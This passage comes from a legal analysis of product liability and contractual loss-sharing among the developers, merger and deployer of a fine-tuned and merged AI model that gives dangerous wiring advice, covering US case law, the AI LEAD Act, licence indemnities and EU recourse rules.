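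Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No court decided whether that was true. The judge refused permission for an early appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

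Other courts may therefore find *Garcia* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. It shows only that one judge thought a company that supplies a model's underlying technology can be a component maker under Florida law.

No later US ruling appears to have decided a claim against the upstream developer of another company's AI product. The largest group of cases can't settle the issue, because OpenAI made both the model and the app. In February, the California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put these cases under joint management, and the National Law Review counts twelve of them. In April, a federal judge let a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI continue, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned only the overlap with state cases.

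### Changes made after release

A manufacturer can often defend itself by proving that someone else substantially altered the product. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Florida follows, strict liability applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user without substantial change and the product does.

Under the Restatement's commentary, liability depends on whether responsibility for preventing the danger has passed to the company that made the changes. A literal reading would always protect P, because P publishes its model so that others can change it, but the commentary rejects such a simple rule. In its examples, someone who sells coffee beans contaminated with arsenic doesn't escape liability just because another company roasts them, but a maker of pig iron probably isn't liable if a distant buyer makes it into an unsafe tricycle.

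If R's fine-tuning taught its model a dangerous wiring instruction and the instruction remained after M averaged the models, R is like the coffee seller. If both models were sound and M caused the error by combining them, then P, Q and R are more like the maker of pig iron.

States disagree about alterations that the manufacturer could have foreseen:

- **New York.** In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a machine's safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a design defect, even if it could have foreseen the change.
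- **New Jersey.** In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), the state's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can remain liable if the alteration was foreseeable and a safer original design would have prevented the injury.
- **North Carolina.** A statute protects the manufacturer unless the alteration followed its instructions or had its "express consent".

In New Jersey, P's liability would depend largely on how precisely it must foresee the change. P knows that people fine-tune and merge its model and could foresee that some changes will weaken its safeguards. It couldn't foresee that Q and R would teach conflicting meanings for a black wire and that M would then average their models. Courts should require P to have foreseen the general kind of danger, not just that someone would change the model. Otherwise, publishing weights would make a developer liable for nearly everything others did with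 them.

In North Carolina, P's licence could count against P because it expressly permits derivatives. M could make the same argument against Q, but not against R, whose licence excludes commercial use. As with the EU directive, courts should require consent to the particular change.

### Warnings

A model can be defective because its developer did not adequately warn of a danger. New York's highest court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of altering its product, even when *Robinson* rules out a claim about the design. The case concerned a meat grinder whose safety guard someone had removed. P could therefore have a duty to warn that merging may weaken the model's refusals.

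P can't warn D's customers directly because it doesn't know who they are. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by warning the company that buys its material, if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. P could put its warnings in the model's documentation and expect fine-tuners to read them.

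It is less reasonable for a supplier to rely on others to pass on warnings when it knows that they often don't. The audits of Hugging Face described earlier found that licence texts and notices frequently disappear as people modify models. If Q left out P's documents, M may never have seen P's warnings. P could reduce this risk with almost no effort by including the most important warnings in the same file as the weights.

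A failure-to-warn claim also requires that the missing warning made a difference. In *Garcia* the judge explained that such a claim fails if the injured person didn't read the warnings supplied or already knew of the danger. M therefore can't blame P for failing to warn about merging if M already knew from its own tests that the merged model gave dangerous answers.

### Whether free release counts

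Strict liability applies to companies in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, sometimes even when they don't charge for them. Under the Restatement (Third), distribution includes giving products away to promote their use or some other commercial activity. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court applied strict liability to a free sample of hair lotion because the company hoped the sample would lead to sales. Florida has extended strict liability to companies that rent products out.

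US law probably treats models much as the EU directive does. A company that publishes weights to attract customers is like the lotion company, while a university group that publishes a model purely for research probably isn't in the business of distributing it. These are analogies, because no US court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights for free is commercial distribution.

### Harm from one of several sources

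An injured person normally has to prove which defendant caused the harm. US courts have relaxed this rule in several situations, and the differences between those situations matter for merged models.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third at almost the same time. One pellet hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. This rule, called alternative liability, usually requires that every defendant acted wrongfully, and that the injured person sues all of them and can't reasonably identify who caused the harm.

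The rule wouldn't help D's customer if only R's model was defective, because Q, unlike either hunter, would have done nothing wrong. Even if both models were defective, an examiner could usually find the cause by rebuilding M's merge without each fine-tuner's changes in turn. US courts can order people outside the lawsuit to hand over evidence, which makes it easier to obtain the weights if their owners are within the courts' reach.

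If Q's changes and R's changes would each have been enough to cause the error, alternative liability doesn't apply. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's Supreme Court approved holding the railway liable if its fire was a material element in the damage. By the same reasoning, both Q and R caused the error, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

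Alternative liability fits distillation better. Suppose a company trains a student model on answers from two teacher models that both give dangerous wiring advice, then loses the records of which answers it used. The developers of both teachers might have been careless, and no affordable test could show which teacher caused the student's error. An injured customer would still have to show that each developer owed a duty to users of a student model it never supplied, which would be difficult.

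*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) went further. Many companies had made DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Few daughters could identify the maker of the pills their mothers had taken. California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each company liable for its own share:

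payment by company i = sᵢ × L

Here L is the injured person's loss and sᵢ is the company's share of sales. A company that sold 20% of the drug would pay $20,000 of a $100,000 loss.

Market-share liability works for DES because the pills were interchangeable, so a company's share of sales is a fair measure of the risk it created. Fine-tunes differ in their training data and faults, and the parents of a merge are usually identifiable from their weights. Illinois's Supreme Court rejected market-share liability even for DES, and most courts have been unwilling to extend it to products that vary in risk.

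Dividing liability by the parents' shares in the average, instead of by market share, could make a developer pay for harm its changes didn't cause. A parent's share measures how strongly its changes affect the weights, not how dangerous those changes are. For M's merge, Q and R would each pay half, even if Q's changes were harmless and R's caused every dangerous answer.

### Negligence

If a court decides that the assistant isn't a product, the customer can still sue for negligence, as the claimants in the California social media case did successfully. The customer would have to prove that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury.

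Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose D's customers ask 10,000 wiring questions a year, M's model answers 30% of them dangerously, and one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to an injury costing $40,000. The expected harm is three injuries a year, or $120,000. If M had left out R's changes and the rate had fallen to 2%, the expected harm would have been $8,000. M could have discovered this difference with a few hundred test questions, which would have cost far less than the $112,000 a year in expected harm avoided.

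In states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, the same comparison would also help the customer in a strict liability case. M could instead have sold the average of P's and Q's models, which costs no more to make or run.

Negligence is much harder to prove against P. The judge in *Garcia* explained that, under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk has a duty of care only if it can control the risk. P controlled its model before publishing it but can't recall the copies or test every merge. P could still be negligent if it published the model without ordinary safety tests.

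OpenAI is making a related argument in the Florida State University case, that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Even if this argument fails for OpenAI, a developer that only publishes weights would have a stronger one, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and can change it at any time.

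### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (US Senate, 2025), a federal bill that would settle some of these questions. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. States could still give injured people stronger protection. According to PolicySoup's online summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill was still in committee in mid-2026. It does not appear to have advanced since.

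The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. M would be a developer because it produced the merged model. The definition of "design" includes fine-tuning and unexpected behaviour, so M couldn't argue that nobody designed a dangerous interaction between Q's and R's changes. A deployer, a company that uses or operates a system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

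The rule on modifications works less well for upstream developers. A developer wouldn't be strictly liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". But a change counts as substantial only if it alters the system's purpose, use, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it.

| Upstream developer | Is M's merge a substantial modification of its model? |
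|---|---|
| P, whose licence allows derivatives | Probably not, because P authorised it |
| Q, which used Apache 2.0 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| R, which forbids commercial use | Possibly, unless R should have expected people to ignore its licence |

P and Q would therefore lose a defence that R might keep, just because they used more permissive licences. They would still be liable only if their own models were defective and caused the harm. But the bill would give developers a reason to restrict even harmless modification. Congress could avoid this by making the defence depend instead on whether the change created the danger.

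Some parts of the bill would help D's customer. A court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. If the developer were bankrupt or outside the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and then try to recover the money. Before offering its model in the United States, a foreign developer such as M would need an agent there to receive legal documents.

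The bill is unclear about how companies would share a loss. If a developer and a deployer both contributed, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability isn't normally limited to a company's own portion. Congress would need to choose between joint and several liability and liability limited to each company's portion.

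### The worked example

Suppose the accident happens in Florida, where both M and D sell their products, and the court accepts that the assistant and the models are products.

| Party | Likely result |
|---|---|
| D | Liable wherever the error came from, because it sold the assistant |
| M | Liable, unless D's own instructions or documents caused the error |
| R | Liable only if its model was defective, its changes caused the error and it published the model for business reasons |
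| Q | Liable only on the same conditions as R |
| P | Probably not liable, unless its base model was defective for uses it promoted or should have expected |

If the error came only from the combination of sound models, the customer can recover from M and D but not from the upstream developers P, Q and R, because they took no part in M's merge. If the court decides that the assistant isn't a product, M is still likely to be liable for failing to test its merge. D's liability would then depend on whether it should have tested the model itself, which seems likely for a tool that gives advice about electricity.

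A Florida court might also lack authority over upstream developers in other states or countries. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), a Japanese company sold valves to a Taiwanese tyre maker, and one of the tyres was involved in an accident in California. The US Supreme Court held that California's courts couldn't hear the tyre maker's claim against the valve maker. An injured Californian would have had a stronger case for jurisdiction, but the ruling would still help R if R only posted its weights online and a German company downloaded them.

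State law can change both who is liable and how much the customer receives:

| State | Rule | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Each company pays only its own percentage of fault | The customer loses the share of any company that can't pay |
| California | Companies that supplied the same defective product can each owe the whole loss | The customer can collect everything from D or M |
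| New York | A substantial alteration can defeat a design claim even if it was foreseeable | P, Q and R have a stronger defence |
| North Carolina | No strict liability, and a customer's own carelessness can defeat the claim | The customer must prove negligence and may receive nothing |

New York courts also require a physical injury for product claims, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). An electric shock meets this condition, but purely financial loss from bad advice would not.

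Suppose the loss is $40,000 and a jury assigns 25% of the fault to the customer, 20% to D, 30% to M and 25% to R. In Florida, D owes $8,000, M owes $12,000 and R owes $10,000. If R has no money, the customer receives only $20,000. In California, under strict liability, the customer could collect the full $30,000 from D or M, which would then have to try to recover R's share. In North Carolina, the customer could lose the whole claim because of their 25% share of the fault.

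## How developers and modifiers divide losses by contract

A court can order M to compensate D's customer in full even if Q and R caused part of the harm. M can then claim their shares from Q and R, a right called recourse in the EU and contribution in the United States. But Q and R wrote the licences for their models, and the terms may take this right away. Some licences also require M to reimburse an upstream developer that has to pay compensation.

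### Disclaimers and indemnities in the licences

A disclaimer limits what a modifier can claim from a developer. In an indemnity, the modifier promises to cover the developer's losses when someone else makes a claim against the developer.

Under the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), a developer supplies its work "AS IS", without promising that it is fit for any purpose. The developer also owes the licensee no damages "unless required by applicable law", for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The licence's only indemnity applies if a company that passes the work on sells its own warranty. That company must then protect the other contributors from any liability that results from the warranty. If it gives no warranty, it owes them nothing under this clause.

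*The MIT License*, published by the Open Source Initiative, has no indemnity. Its disclaimer is shorter and broader, excluding "any claim, damages or other liability" with no exception for what the law requires.

Meta excludes liability for fewer kinds of loss in the Llama 4 licence, only lost profits and various indirect losses. But licensees must indemnify Meta against "any claim by any third party" related to their use or distribution of Llama 4. Other developers require even broader indemnities.

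| Licence | What the developer excludes | What the licensee must cover | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | All damages, unless the law requires them | Claims resulting from the licensee's own extra promises | Not stated |
| MIT | All liability | Nothing | Not stated |
| Llama 4 | Lost profits and indirect losses | Third-party claims related to using or distributing Llama 4 | California |
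| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | All damages, unless the law requires them | The same for NVIDIA's model, derivatives and outputs | Delaware |
| Tencent HunyuanImage 3.0 | All damages, as far as the law allows | The same for Tencent's model and derivatives, including other people's use of them | Hong Kong |

The indemnity in the NVIDIA agreement is easy to miss. NVIDIA (2026) took most of the text from Apache and begins by stating that the agreement is intended to allow permissive use. The indemnity is a single sentence at the end of the section on additional warranties, where Apache has only a narrow clause. NVIDIA's Community Model License, an older-style licence, more explicitly requires licensees to defend NVIDIA and its staff against claims over products built with its models or derivatives, and to pay legal fees and fines.

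P's licence follows Llama 4's, so M must indemnify P if it accepted P's licence. Meta's clause doesn't mention derivatives, but M used P's weights to make the merged model, and a claim about that model is probably "related to" that use. Accepting P's licence would put M's permissions in order but also make it owe the indemnity. M is probably still right to accept, because P is the developer least likely to be liable for the accident.

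The indemnity may end if P terminates the licence. Meta's list of clauses that survive termination omits the indemnity, while Tencent's includes it. Under terms like Meta's, M could argue that it owes P nothing for accidents after termination. Its argument would be weaker for earlier accidents.

### Several indemnities for the same loss

Suppose R's licence contains an indemnity like P's, and D's customer wins €900,000 against M, P and R together. The customer collects €600,000 from M, €200,000 from P and €100,000 from R. M must reimburse P and R, so it bears the whole €900,000. It doesn't pay more than that in damages, because an indemnity covers only what a developer lost and the customer is compensated only once.

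Legal costs add up across the two indemnities. Meta's clause doesn't mention them, but California's Civil Code normally includes reasonable defence costs in an indemnity against claims. If P and R each spend €80,000 on lawyers and both indemnities cover it, M's total rises to €1,060,000, plus its own legal fees. M would be paying for P's lawyers, who would probably argue that R's changes caused the error, and for R's lawyers, who would blame P's base model.

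Q and R also built on P's model, so if they accepted P's licence, they owe P the same indemnity as M does. P may claim its €200,000 from any of the three but can't collect it more than once. The licence doesn't specify how the three should share the cost. A court could divide it equally or by fault.

Different licences can also mean that disputes over one accident go to several courts. An American company whose product calls Llama 4, HunyuanImage 3.0 and an NVIDIA model would have to resolve disputes with Meta in California's courts and with Tencent in Hong Kong's. NVIDIA's agreement is governed by Delaware law, but its disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. The courts could disagree about which model caused the harm, and the company might have to indemnify all three developers even though their defences contradict each other.

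### What paid suppliers cover

Companies that sell access to a model often indemnify their customers, but usually only against intellectual property claims. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms of service, reports that Meta covers damages finally awarded in certain infringement cases for paying users of its Llama API, but not for free users. It also reports that the same terms require developers to indemnify Meta for claims arising from their own apps. If D had built its assistant on this service, Meta wouldn't indemnify D for the customer's injury, and D might have to indemnify Meta for any claim against it.

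Vendors' indemnities also commonly exclude claims arising because the customer modified the model or combined it with another company's products. These exclusions are reasonable for vendors, who can test and price only what they supply, but they remove much of the protection for anyone who combines models. Suppose D sends a photograph to one vendor's model and passes the description to another vendor's model, which produces text that infringes someone's copyright. Each vendor could argue that the combination caused the infringement. D would have to show from its logs that one model produced the infringing text independently of the other.

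M's sale to D is also paid supply, so D can ask M for an indemnity against injury claims. M can charge for the indemnity, but should first work out whether it could recover any of what it pays out from Q or R. If their disclaimers are enforceable, M would be insuring D against faults in models that nobody has guaranteed to M.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the company giving it can pay, so insurance matters. Liability policies generally cover what a company owes by law but often exclude, with some exceptions, anything extra it agreed to by contract. M's policy might therefore cover the compensation M owes the customer but not what M must reimburse P. M should check this, and whether the policy excludes AI, before it accepts a licence with an indemnity.

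### How far EU law allows this

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a disclaimer to avoid liability to an injured person. Companies have much more freedom to divide losses among themselves by contract. The directive gives a company that has paid the injured person a right to pursue the others that are liable, but leaves the details to national law.

This right applies only against companies liable under the directive, so M cannot use it against anyone upstream if the danger came only from combining two sound models. If R is a non-commercial university group, M would need another ground in national law, such as negligence, to recover anything from R.

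The directive has a special rule for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds software into its product has no recourse against the software's maker if two conditions hold:

- The software's maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. That means fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies.
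- The manufacturer agreed by contract to waive its recourse.

According to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's text (2024), legislators wanted to support innovation by small software companies, and companies in some member states already made such agreements. The size test applies on one date only, so R would keep its protection if it later grew large. A start-up controlled by a large group wouldn't qualify.

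It is unclear whether an ordinary open-source disclaimer counts as a waiver of recourse. The Apache licence excludes damages under any legal theory but doesn't mention recourse, and M could argue that it is claiming a share of a common debt rather than damages. A small developer would be safer adding a sentence that expressly waives recourse. The waiver would bind only companies that agreed to it, so if D paid the customer and had never accepted R's terms, D could still claim from R.

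P may be too large for the special rule, but waivers and indemnities in favour of larger developers should still be valid if the law that governs the contract allows them. The rule could be read as banning such waivers, but that seems wrong. The directive leaves recourse to national law, and the preamble presents the rule as support for small companies, not as a limit on large ones.

German law would let developers exclude less liability than the licences claim. German courts usually strike out an unfair standard term completely instead of narrowing it, and a phrase such as "unless required by applicable law" generally doesn't save the term. A disclaimer that also covers gross negligence, as MIT's does, is therefore of doubtful validity. Even without a valid disclaimer, the developer's liability may be limited, because many German lawyers compare a free licence to a gift, and a giver is normally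 liable to the recipient only for intent and gross negligence. It is unsettled whether that limit also applies to recourse.

These German rules won't apply to every licence M uses. The Apache and MIT licences don't specify a governing law, so a court in the EU would normally apply the law of the developer's country to the contract. P's licence specifies Californian law, and a German court would usually apply that law if the contract is between businesses in different countries.

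### Contribution and indemnity in the United States

Each state has its own rules on sharing a loss. In Florida, M would have little to recover because it normally pays only its own share. California lets a company that paid more than its share recover from the others in proportion to fault, a rule its Supreme Court adopted in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). North Carolina divides the loss into equal shares, and its statute forbids courts to consider who was more at fault. In New York, a company that settles with the injured person gives up its right to contribution from the others, so M might do better to wait for a judgment.

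States also disagree on whether an indemnity covers the protected company's own negligence. Texas requires the contract to state such coverage specifically, under *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987). California courts usually don't apply a general clause to a company's active negligence. Meta's and P's clauses are both general. If P published its model after seeing dangerous wiring answers in its own tests, M would have a good argument that it need not indemnify P.

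Texas also has a statute that shifts losses in the opposite direction to the community licences. It requires manufacturers to indemnify sellers for product liability losses, unless the seller's own fault caused the loss. A shop that only resold D's assistant could use the statute to recover those losses from D.

### The AI Act's model terms

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, and it allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for those agreements. Article 25, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the office to publish any such terms free of charge and to consider the needs of particular sectors. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the duty to make an agreement, but the sentence on voluntary terms doesn't mention them. This is probably an oversight, since a model is a component.

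In June 2026 Schnurr still treated the model terms as a possibility. Schnurr recommends that agreements also cover what happens if cooperation fails, for example if a supplier can't or won't provide information, but warns that the weaker party may not be able to negotiate this. For D's ranking tool, the agreement could require M to pay for a new conformity assessment if M replaces its model without notice. Article 25 doesn't require such a clause, because it covers information and assistance, not who bears a loss.

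Public authorities already have a template in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), although it is a working document and not an official position. A city that buys D's ranking tool could use these clauses in its contract with D, but that contract would not bind M.

### The worked example

A court orders M to pay D's customer €900,000. It attributes 50% of the fault to M, 30% to Q and 20% to R, and none to P or D. If L is the loss and sᵢ is a company's share of the fault, M can recover from each company:

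recovery from company i = sᵢ × L

That gives €270,000 from Q and €180,000 from R, and M bears the other €450,000. Contract terms and insolvency change the result.

| Situation | From Q | From R | M bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract terms | €270,000 | €180,000 | €450,000 |
| Q's and R's disclaimers are enforceable | €0 | €0 | €900,000 |
| Only Q's disclaimer is enforceable | €0 | €180,000 | €720,000 |
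| R is a small enterprise and M waived recourse against it | €270,000 | €0 | €630,000 |
| R can't pay, and M and Q share the shortfall | €337,500 | €0 | €562,500 |
| R can't pay, and M bears the whole shortfall | €270,000 | €0 | €630,000 |
| Equal shares, as in North Carolina | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |

If R can't pay, German law divides R's €180,000 among the remaining companies. M's and Q's shares are in the ratio 5 to 3, so M pays another €112,500 and Q another €67,500. California has a similar rule. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for when the liable companies are insolvent, but these cover only injured people, so M couldn't use one to recover R's share.

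Q's disclaimer costs M €270,000 in this example, probably far more than M would have spent testing the merged model before selling it. M can't negotiate with Q over a free download, so it can only choose other parent models, raise its price to D, or find the fault before a customer does.

The result can also depend on whom the customer sues. Suppose M and D negotiated a contract that limits M's liability to D, including for recourse, to €100,000. If the customer collects the €900,000 from D, D can recover €100,000 from M, and €450,000 from Q and R if no disclaimers apply. D then loses €350,000, although the court found it not at fault. If the customer collects from M, D loses nothing, because the limit reduces what M owes D and doesn't require D to pay M. D should therefore ask for a higher limit on injury claims, or for an indemnity that the limit doesn't cover.
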